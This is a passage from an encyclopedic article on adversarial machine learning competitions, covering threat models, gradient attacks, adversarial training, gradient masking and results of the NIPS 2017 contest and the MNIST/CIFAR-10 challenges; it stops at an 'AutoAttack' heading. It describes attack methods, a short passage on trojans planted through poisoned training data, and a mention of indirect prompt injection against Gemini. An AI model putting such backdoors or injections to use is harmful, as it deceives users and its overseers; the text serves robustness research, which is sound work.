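# Competitions, challenges and government programs in adversarial machine learning

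## Attacks on machine learning models and the ways a contest can measure robustness

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make trained models fail, and of how to build models that resist such attacks. The standard example is an attack on an image classifier, a program trained on labelled photographs to identify what a picture shows. An attacker alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier misidentifies it. Malware scanners and spam filters have the same weakness, and language models have a less clearly defined version of it.

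Since 2017, much of this research has run through public contests, standing leaderboards and government programs. Google Brain organized a contest for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. DARPA and IARPA, two US government research agencies, later funded multi-year programs, and companies and universities ran contests on images, malware and eventually chatbots. Every organizer had to decide what counts as an attack and how to score the results. Critics say these decisions pushed researchers toward artificial attacks, especially tiny changes to pixels.

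### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made to cause a trained model to err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early account of why tiny changes are enough. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts each of *n* input values by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. An image has thousands of values, so these small shifts can add up to a large change. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to work on them too.

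A model's robustness depends on the attack, so researchers state a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that even people with no interest in security need a threat model, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

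An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, which is harder. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) preferred targeted attacks on classifiers trained on ImageNet, because this large photograph collection has many similar classes and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error. People who propose defences usually test against untargeted attacks, because a model that resists those also resists targeted ones.

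The contentious part is what the attacker may change. Most work on images uses a norm-bounded perturbation, in which the attacker may change the image as long as the size of the change, measured by some norm, stays below a fixed limit called epsilon (ε). The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A common limit is an L-infinity ε of 8/255. A digital image usually stores each pixel as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ε of 8/255 therefore means eight levels. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, and may change every other value in the image by up to eight levels too. An L2 limit instead caps the combined change across all values. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, an L2 limit of 0.5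 allows the attacker to change one value by about 127 levels, or all of them by a little over two.

The limit is needed because an attacker who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog has not fooled the classifier. The norm is a crude proxy for the requirement that the true class stay the same. Someone smuggling a malicious file past a scanner does not care how many bytes change, as long as the file still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They defend it because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail in realistic settings too, so success is necessary but not sufficient. Progress even on this narrow problem has been slow. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it a "toy" problem in *Position* and say it remains largely unsolved.

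Some attacks are not bound by a limit on the size of the change. An adversarial patch is a visible, localized pattern, often printable, that causes a vision model to make errors. The attacker can change the small region it covers by any amount. A printed patch has to work through a camera, from varying angles and in varying light, so the attacker has less control than when editing the file directly. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that the model gets wrong but whose true class is clear to people, however the input was made. This is closer to what a real attacker can do, but someone has to judge whether the true class is clear.

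### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights but may be able to query the model, meaning send it inputs and see its outputs.

An attacker who cannot query the target model relies on transfer. He builds an adversarial example on other models, often ones he has trained himself on similar data, and hopes that the target makes the same mistake. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' report on the NIPS contest, says that between a few percent and almost all examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. An example that fools several models at once is more likely to transfer.

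An attacker who can query the model has more information than one who cannot. Some models return a probability for every class, but in a decision-based attack the attacker sees only the final label and has to search along the boundary between one label and another. The resulting image can be nearly as close to the original as one from a good white-box attack, but finding it takes many queries. Carlini and colleagues remark that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are not unusual.

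An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of how the particular defence it targets works. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, security researchers assume that the attacker has this knowledge and that the defender can keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as an encryption key.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

A white-box attacker can turn the machinery of training against the model. Training computes the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the pixels to make the loss larger. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

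$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its true label, θ the weights and *L* the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction in which a small change to each value in the image raises the loss. Taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude, so each value moves up or down by the full ε. With an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

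The method is fast, but the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, and a full step of ε may land somewhere the description no longer fits. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection. Under an L-infinity limit, projection clips any value more than ε from the original to the nearest edge of the permitted range. With a limit of eight levels and a step of two, a red value that starts at 120 might go to 122, 124 and back to 122, but never above 128. The attack normally starts from a random point within the limit. The momentum attack, which won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest, is a variant that also uses the gradients of earlier steps.

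Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on a given image. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep the average of these worst losses low. In practice, each training step alters a batch of images by running projected gradient descent against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images.

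If the inner search always found the maximum loss, a low result would guarantee robustness to the allowed perturbations, but nobody can promise that it does on a neural network. Mądry and colleagues offered evidence, though not proof, that it comes close. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images, and the resulting loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers.

Training against a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that training on one-step attacks sharply curved the loss near each image, so that a single gradient pointed the wrong way. One-step attacks on the trained model became less effective, but adversarial examples made on undefended models still fooled it. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples remain but the gradient no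 longer helps an attacker find them.

### Attacks through training

The attacks above are all evasion attacks, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data instead. Poisoning can plant a trojan, also called a backdoor, which is a deliberately hidden behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, word or feature. For example, a classifier might read every road sign correctly except those with a small yellow square, which it reads as speed limits.

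A trigger, such as a yellow square, can look exactly like an adversarial patch, but it works only if somebody has tampered with the model, whereas a patch exploits a weakness that nobody put there deliberately.

A defender may receive a finished model and have to say whether it contains a trojan, without knowing the trigger. One approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Organizers usually score trojan detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or, for trojans, of triggered inputs) that produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

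### Why robustness is hard to score

A contest can easily measure ordinary accuracy by running a model on held-back labelled images and counting the correct answers. This works because the held-back images come from the same distribution as the images the model will later be used on. An attacker can use images from outside that distribution, including kinds the defender hasn't thought of.

Random testing does not help much in measuring robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Attackers search for failures deliberately, so evaluators have to as well. If an evaluator finds none, either there were none to find or the search was inadequate. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which one successful attack is enough to break a defence,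 while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to resist changes of up to eight levels in each pixel's colour values. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 86.0% of images altered by an attack that used an undefended copy of the network. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, and under projected gradient descent to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. All of these measurements are valid, but only the lowest comes near the model's accuracy against the worst alterations the limit allows.

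Authors have a poor record of measuring the robustness of their own defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single conference in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one in part. By 2020 nearly everyone was testing defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, using well-known tools, although most of the defences had been through adaptive testing by their authors. A common fault in that testing was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

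Poor attack software can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result that any tested attack achieved. One standard attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, so a researcher using the second library would have greatly overestimated a model's robustness.

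A mathematical proof would settle whether a defence is robust, but deep networks are hard to prove things about, and existing proofs generally cover a specific set of images and don't extend to others. Kurakin and colleagues therefore argued for a contest as a "useful intermediate form of evaluation", less conclusive than a proof but much closer to real conditions than a test by the defence's own author, because independent teams build the attacks and both sides want to win. A contest also helps researchers who develop attacks. When a new attack succeeds, a researcher cannot easily tell whether it is strong or whether he implemented the defence badly, and a contest supplies defences that other people have done their best to get right.

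A defence that survives a contest has survived only the attacks that the entrants found before the deadline. Outsiders who must submit attacks without seeing the defence may also be weaker testers than its author, who knows how it works. The strength of a contest result as evidence of robustness therefore depends on the rules.

### The choices an organizer makes

A contest's rules may let the attacker change every pixel of an image by a few levels, add a patch of any colour, alter a file's bytes as long as the program still runs, or change anything at all. Tight limits make entries easy to compare and allow automatic judging, while looser limits are more realistic but may require human judges.

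Another rule fixes what the attacker knows, from the model's full weights to only the task it performs. A closely related rule limits the number of queries. A decision-based attack that needs 100,000 queries per image is no threat in a contest that allows 1,000, so a defence may rank well because of a limit that doesn't apply outside the contest.

A contest's measure of robustness also depends on who moves last. If defenders submit first and attackers can study the submissions, the attacks are adaptive. If both sides submit blind, the attackers have to guess what defences they will face. If defenders move last, they can tune their models to attacks they have already seen, which makes the defences look strongest. The order matters for language models as well as image classifiers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's language model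 from instructions hidden in the material it reads, observes that many academic evaluations still use non-adaptive attacks, although a real attacker who knew how the defence worked would probably optimize against it.

Finally, the organizer has to turn many results into one score. The average-case score of a defence is its mean accuracy over all attacks, and its worst-case score is its accuracy against the single attack that hurts it most. These can disagree about which defence is better. Here are two invented defences facing three invented attacks:

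| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average-case score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 95% | 93% | 10% | 66% | 10% |
| Defence B | 60% | 58% | 56% | 58% | 56% |

Defence A has the higher average score but a much lower minimum. It is the better choice if attackers pick their methods at random. If they can find out which defence they face and choose accordingly, they will all use attack 3, against which A offers almost no protection. The average also depends on which attacks are entered. Ten more entries resembling attack 1 would raise A's average to about 88% without making it safer.

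A defence's lowest accuracy under any single attack can still overstate its robustness, because an attacker can use a different attack on each image. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Defence B fails on 40%, 42% and 44% of images under the three attacks. If these are largely the same images, its score stays near 56%, but if they hardly overlap, it could drop to zero. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice, accuracy under the strongest single attack is often close to this stricter score.

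Kurakin and colleagues ranked the 2017 entries by the average, and computed the minimum only after the contest was over.

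## The NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences

Google Brain announced the competition in May 2017, opened it at the start of July on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and closed it on 1 October. It had three tracks, for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Attackers submitted programs that altered images, and defenders submitted classifiers meant to resist both kinds of attack. The organizers ran every attack on every image, then ran every defence on every altered image. The final round drew 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

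### Rules and scoring

The task was to sort photographs into the ImageNet classes, so entrants could start from existing classifiers and spend their time on the adversarial part. Kurakin and colleagues wanted images that nobody could have tuned a model to, so they collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained classifier and checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 of these images for development, and the organizers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round. The images were easy to classify. Tramèr and colleagues report that one of the contest's baseline models, which they supplied, classified 97.9% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with about 80% of ImageNet's own test images.

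Attackers could neither see nor query the defences, so they relied on adversarial examples transferring from other models. (The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge would allow queries.) The organizers split the images into batches of 100 and drew an L-infinity limit for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels out of 255. They told the attack the limit and clipped any image that exceeded it. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. Four of the five best untargeted attacks took more than 420 seconds, so the time limit probably restricted how many models and steps an attacker could use.

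An attack earned one point each time it fooled one defence on one image. The score of an untargeted attack *a* was the share of possible points it won:

$$S(a) = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \mathrm{Acc}(d, a)$$

Here *D* is the set of defences, and Acc(*d*, *a*) is the share of images that defence *d* still classified correctly after attack *a* had altered them. A targeted attack also received a target class for each image, and scored only if the defence answered with that class. The score of a defence was its mean accuracy over the set *A* of all attacks, untargeted and targeted together:

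$$S(d) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{Acc}(d, a)$$

Only programs that processed every image counted towards *D* and *A*, so nobody gained or lost points because an opponent's program crashed. The worst-case score replaces that mean with a minimum:

$$S_{worst}(d) = \min_{a \in A} \mathrm{Acc}(d, a)$$

### The baseline becomes public

Entrants could test their programs in three development rounds before the final one. In the first, at the beginning of August, the baseline from Tramèr and colleagues scored 95.3% and ranked first of 70 entries, more than five points ahead of the next. They had made it with ensemble adversarial training, which adds to the training data adversarial examples made on other, fixed models. The model being trained has no influence on those examples, so it cannot lower its loss by making its own gradients useless to the attack.

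Its makers then published the model, so anyone could compute gradients on it. In the final round its accuracy averaged 77.3%, which put it 56th, and fell to 1.9% against at least one attack. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because attacks improved from round to round. But 1.9% is typical of a white-box attack, and Tramèr and colleagues had already found that the model did not resist multi-step attacks by someone with its weights.

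According to Tramèr and colleagues, most of the final submissions to the defence track built on the published model, often by processing the image before passing it to the model. Attackers in the final round therefore knew a good deal about many of the defences they faced, but not what processing each entrant had added.

### The momentum attack

TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind its two winning attacks. The method addresses a trade-off in which taking more steps makes an attack stronger against the source model but less effective against other models. A one-step attack relies on a linear approximation that is too crude to fool even the source model reliably. A multi-step attack follows the source model's loss so closely that it exploits quirks other models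 do not share, much as a model can overfit its training data. With Inception-v3 as the source model and each pixel changed by at most 16 levels, a ten-step attack fooled the source model every time and a one-step attack did so 72.3% of the time. On a related model, Inception-v4, the same images succeeded 22.8% of the time for the ten-step attack and 28.2% for the one-step attack.

Their remedy comes from the training of neural networks, where momentum means updating the weights with a running total of past gradients as well as the current one. The attack does the same with the pixels:

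$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_{x} L(x_t, y)}{\left\| \nabla_{x} L(x_t, y) \right\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the current image and divides it by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, so that a step with an unusually large gradient does not dominate the total. He multiplies the running total *g* by a decay factor μ and adds the normalised gradient. Then he moves every colour value up or down by α, according to the sign of the total. With *T* steps he sets α to ε/*T*, so the image cannot leave the permitted range. In a batch with a limit ε of 16 levels, an attack with ten steps uses an α of 1.6 levels.

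Suppose the normalized gradients for one colour value over three steps are 5, −3 and 1, in arbitrary units. The plain multi-step attack moves the value up, down and up, so it finishes one step above where it started. With μ equal to 1, the setting TsAIL used, the running totals are 5, 2 and 3, so the value moves up three times.

Momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v4 to 48.8% without lowering the rate on the source model. Dong and colleagues attribute this to steadier step directions, which help the attack escape small regions where only the source model errs. They also offer a simpler explanation, that steadier steps produce a larger total change under the L2 norm within the same L-infinity limit, and the larger change may by itself improve transfer.

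The other half of the method is to attack several models at once. Dong and colleagues fuse *K* models into one by averaging their logits, the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

They then ran the momentum attack on the fused model. To compare fusion methods, they attacked three classifiers together and tested the images on a held-out Inception-v3. Averaging the logits fooled it 87.9% of the time, averaging the probabilities 83.3% and averaging the losses 81.9%. Models with ensemble adversarial training were more robust. Even with six source models, the attack fooled the held-out adversarially trained model on only 23.3% to 40.3% of images.

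TsAIL's untargeted entry attacked eight public models. Four of them were adversarially trained, including the published baseline. Seven of the models had equal weight, and the eighth had a quarter of that weight. The attack took ten steps per image and fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average.

The targeted track was harder. The team saw no transfer in its targeted tests, so it gave up on unknown models and attacked popular public ones, hoping that defenders had used them. For perturbation limits below 8 levels, it attacked two models for 40 steps, with two-thirds of the weight on the published baseline. For larger limits, it attacked five models for 20 steps. This scored 40.2%, ahead of the runner-up's 36.9%. Every targeted attack in the contest failed completely against at least one defence, so the 40.2% probably largely reflects how many defenders had built on the same few models.

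### The guided denoiser and its rivals

Adversarial changes look like noise, so an obvious defence is to clean the image before classifying it. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a network to predict and subtract the noise in an altered image, penalizing any remaining pixel difference from the original photograph. On images from attacks that used the classifier's own gradients, with perturbations of 16 levels, this denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel difference, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly worse than the 14.4% without it. The remaining difference grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, and near the top it was almost as large as the disturbance from the uncleaned image.

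TsAIL's solution was to measure the error near the top of the classifier instead of in the pixels. Writing x̂ for the denoised image and *f*ₗ for the output of the classifier's layer *l*, the denoiser's loss is

$$L = \left\| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \right\|_1$$

In training, the team attacked a clean photograph *x*, passed the altered version through the denoiser to get x̂, ran x and x̂ through the classifier and compared the outputs of a high layer. They then adjusted only the denoiser's weights to reduce the difference, which requires no labels. A version that compared logits reached 69.2% accuracy on the same images that the pixel-based denoiser had failed on. On images transferred from a different model it reached 72.2%, compared with 41.0% for the undefended classifier and 62.0% for an ensemble adversarially trained one. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only half a percentage point.

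This denoiser's output images had more pixel noise than the adversarial images it was given. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser partly removes the attack and partly adds a helpful perturbation.

For the contest, the team compared outputs at the last convolutional layer before the classes are scored. It put a separate denoiser in front of each of four pretrained classifiers and averaged the classifiers' logits. It trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack. Most were multi-step attacks on several models at once, as were the strongest entries in the attack tracks.

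The runner-up, a team called iyswim, did no training. It used the published baseline but randomly resized and padded each image first. The image, originally 299 pixels on a side, was resized to a random size from 310 to 330 pixels, then placed at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, with the rest filled with zeros. An image resized to 320 pixels can sit in 144 positions (12 × 12). The team also flipped the image half the time, repeated the procedure 30 times and averaged the predictions. It reasoned that an attacker tunes a perturbation to exact pixel positions, so moving the pixels should make the perturbation less effective. The baseline alone averaged 77.3%, and with the random operations it averaged 92.4%.

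Yerkebulan Berdibekov, competing alone as erko, placed fourth with a still simpler defence. He replaced each pixel with the median of a two-by-two window and fed the result to several adversarially trained models. He notes that attackers adapted during the contest by using smoother perturbations, which survived such filtering and fooled smoothing defences as much as 50 to 60% of the time.

### Averages and worst cases

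The organizers' results for some of the defences show how little the ranking depended on the strongest attack:

| Rank | Team | Method | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TsAIL | Guided denoisers on four classifiers | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | JPEG compression, rotation, shifting, zooming | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | Median filter | 91.2% | 29.2% |
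| 24 | Rafael Moraes | Random changes before the published baseline | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline | Ensemble adversarial training | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence, TsAIL, classified 691,044 altered images correctly. Its average score was 0.953, so it was tested on about 725,000 images, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. (Entrants submitted 156 attacks, and the other 11 presumably failed to process some images.) Misclassifying every image from one attack therefore lowered a defence's score by less than 0.7 percentage points. TsAIL led by almost three points, so it could have failed completely against four more attacks and still have come first.

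It misclassified 33,956 images in all, and about 4,400 (13%) of these were from the attack that was most effective against it. Moraes's entry misclassified many more images overall and finished 24th, but no attack fooled it on more than 46.4% of the images, the lowest maximum among the 107 defences.

Many of the attacks in the average were weak. The organizers' best untargeted attack, the one-step fast gradient sign method from 2014, ranked 44th with a score of 34.6%, so about half of the 91 entries did no better. The average also included 65 targeted attacks, which rarely transferred and probably made it even easier for defences to score well. Because the pixel limits varied, even the worst-case scores are averages over mild and severe settings. Moraes's 53.6% would presumably have been lower if the limit had always been 16 levels.

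Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences using their method, ensemble adversarial training, did better in the worst case. The results in the table are mixed. Moraes built on their model, but two of the four classifiers in the winning entry were also trained with the method, and the baseline alone had the lowest worst-case score in the table, though attackers had its weights.

Averages also hid weak results in the attack tracks. TsAIL's untargeted attack had the highest mean but fooled its toughest opponent on only 13.6% of images. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang of Sony, averaged half a point less (77.7%) but never fell below 34.1%. A team from the Japanese company Preferred Networks came fourth with a different approach, a neural network that turns a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The network often erased fine texture and added jigsaw-like patterns, which caused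 classifiers to label the images "jigsaw puzzle". This attack came first in another participant's unofficial ranking, which used a method similar to Google's PageRank. The team took that as a sign that the attack worked especially well against strong defences.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that practical systems might achieve reasonable robustness against black-box attacks. The winning defence's average accuracy supports this conclusion, but its worst-case accuracy of 11.8% does not, because the attack came from a competitor who could neither see nor query the defence.

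### Attacks on the winning defences

Liao and colleagues had also reported good results against "white-box" attacks, but the attacker in those tests knew the classifier and not the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct word. In April 2018 Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini concluded in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that the denoiser was not robust to adversarial examples. Random resizing and padding was also not robust against attackers who knew about it. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), an entrant's paper from a later contest that reused the rules, both defences had at least resisted the transfer attacks of their time.

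Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) later improved transfer attacks in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, using the random resizing and padding that the iyswim team had used as a defence. The group included all of iyswim's members. At each step, their attack resizes and pads the image with some probability before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions. They tested it on rebuilt versions of the top three defences and on three baseline models, using the contest's pixel limits and TsAIL's eight source models and settings. Their attack succeeded 73.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for TsAIL's.

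Those averages hide most of what happened, because all three baselines were among the eight source models and both attacks beat them almost every time:

| Target | Momentum attack | Momentum with input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser (1st) | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (2nd) | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| Other image transformations (3rd) | 46.6% | 64.4% |
| Three baselines, mean | 97.1% | 94.5% |

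Against the three real defences, the attack's mean success rate rose from 35.7% to 51.4%, a much larger gain than in the headline figures. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since the attack included the operation that the second-placed team had relied on. But its success rate also rose by almost 18 points against the third-placed entry, which used different transformations. The denoiser still stopped four out of five images.

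### The contest's images as a test set

Researchers who study transfer still use the contest's images, usually under the name "ImageNet-compatible dataset". The set they use has 1,000 images, so it appears to be the development set, and each image has a true label and a target label. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) adopts it "following the previous studies". *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also uses some of the contest's defences as targets, including the guided denoiser and random resizing and padding. The momentum attack is still used too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that compares many transfer attacks on these images, builds several other kinds of attack on it by default.

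Two papers from August 2026 still use the contest's images. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses them as its primary dataset, and *IDATA* (2026) calls the set "a standard benchmark for transferability evaluation". *IDATA* uses the photographs to test an unrestricted attack, which generates images with a diffusion model and does not follow the contest's pixel limits. Its targets include modern vision transformers and models from the contest's era that were trained with ensemble adversarial training.

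The organizers say they collected new photographs to avoid reusing ImageNet's, but some of these papers get the source of the images wrong. The input-transpose paper describes them as a random draw from ImageNet, and the perspective-invariant paper describes them as part of ImageNet's 2012 challenge set. Tramèr and colleagues also called the contest's test data a subset of ImageNet.

*SCOOTER* (2025), which proposes a way to have people judge unrestricted adversarial examples, acknowledges that the field mostly uses datasets like the competition's and explains why it does not. Several of the competition's images carry watermarks or other edits, or look edited to some people, which matters if human judges have to say whether an image has been altered. The uniform image size is also unrealistic. *SCOOTER* also required clean images that the target model easily classifies correctly, because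 otherwise some attacks would succeed with little or no effort.

The organizers kept 5,000 images secret because entrants could tune their programs to any image they had. Huang, for example, chose his step sizes and source models by trial and error on the 1,000 public development images. Researchers now report results on those same public images, as papers have for years, without the safeguard of a secret test set. The public set is also small, so a success rate near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. Comparing two attacks on the same images reduces that error, but a lead of a point or two is still weak evidence that one attack transfers better.

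## Public robustness challenges on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the leaderboards that followed

In the same summer as the NIPS competition, Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT opened two smaller, simpler contests. For each, the group trained one network and invited anyone to attack it. Entrants could submit only attacks, which were scored solely by the network's accuracy on the attacked images. The MNIST challenge, on handwritten digits, opened in June 2017, and the CIFAR-10 challenge, on small colour photographs, followed in July.

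### One network, open to attack

The group trained both networks adversarially with projected gradient descent, the method it had just published. *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 levels. That can turn a black pixel dark grey, but the digits usually stay legible because they are nearly pure black and white. *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which used colour photographs, allowed only 8 levels.

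An entrant altered all 10,000 test images and emailed the file to the organizers. They checked that the change to every pixel was within the limit, ran the network on the images, and replied with its accuracy and its prediction for each image.

The group kept the weights secret at first, so attackers had to rely on transfer attacks. They had the architecture, the training code and two public networks to practise on, one adversarially trained and one trained normally. The group published a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret file so anyone could later check that the released network was the one people had attacked. It released the MNIST weights on 19 October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights on 10 December, then added a white-box leaderboard for each challenge. The MNIST challenge accepted entries until May 2022.

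For each phase, the table gives the network's accuracy under the best attack the organizers supplied at the start and under the best later attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Challenge and phase | Best attack at the start | Best later attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black-box | 96.08% (June 2017) | 92.76% (September 2017) |
| MNIST, white-box | 89.62% (November 2017) | 88.00% (August 2021) |
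| CIFAR-10, black-box | 63.39% (July 2017) | none |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 47.04% (December 2017) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

The best black-box attack on MNIST used AdvGAN, a neural network trained to generate perturbations. The CIFAR-10 black-box list contains only four attacks, all from the organizers. The strongest used the public adversarially trained network as its source. A single-step attack left accuracy at 67.25% when it used that network and at 85.23% when it used the normally trained one.

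In their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest white-box attacks, and more than 95% and 64% against transfer attacks. Their MNIST transfer figure turned out to be at least two percentage points too high, but the white-box figures held up well.

On MNIST, the single-step fast gradient sign method lowered the network's accuracy to 96.36%, and 100 steps of projected gradient descent lowered it to 92.52%. Restarting that attack from 50 random points lowered it to 89.62%. Twelve later entries, over almost four years, lowered it only another 1.62 points, to 88%. Most of the progress therefore came from running a known attack more thoroughly. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true figure could be below 88%, but the slow decline makes a large hidden weakness within the 0.3 perturbation limit unlikely.

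### Gradient masking and the value of a fixed target

Many defences of the time looked robust because they masked the gradient that attackers follow. This can happen by accident. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability of the true class. If the true class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 5, and the other classes are ignored, the runner-up has a probability of about 0.7%, and the gradient is small but usable. If every logit becomes 100 times larger, the difference is 500 and the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Scaling the logits does not change the predicted class for any image, so the classifier is no more robust than before.

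In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and projected gradient descent had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine new defences masked their gradients, and traced this to three causes. Some defences contained a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others made random choices, so the gradient changed between runs. Still others ran such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

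When a defence includes a step with no useful derivative, the attacker runs the defence normally to get its output but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). When a defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

An open challenge on a fixed network avoids part of this problem. A defence's author may stop testing when his own attack fails, but outsiders competing for a leaderboard place have a reason to try other attacks.

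The results also provide two checks for gradient masking. If a network masks its gradients, examples made on other models often work better than a direct attack. On CIFAR-10 they worked much worse, leaving accuracy at 63.39%, while white-box attacks lowered it to below 45%. An attack that uses no gradients should also do much better than gradient attacks on a masked network. On MNIST, the gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.00% reached by the strongest attack on the leaderboard.

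The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges tested only two networks. The organisers hoped that other researchers would open their own defences to attack in the same way, but each new defence would have needed many attackers. Croce and Hein instead tried to write software that could attack defences competently.

### AutoAttack

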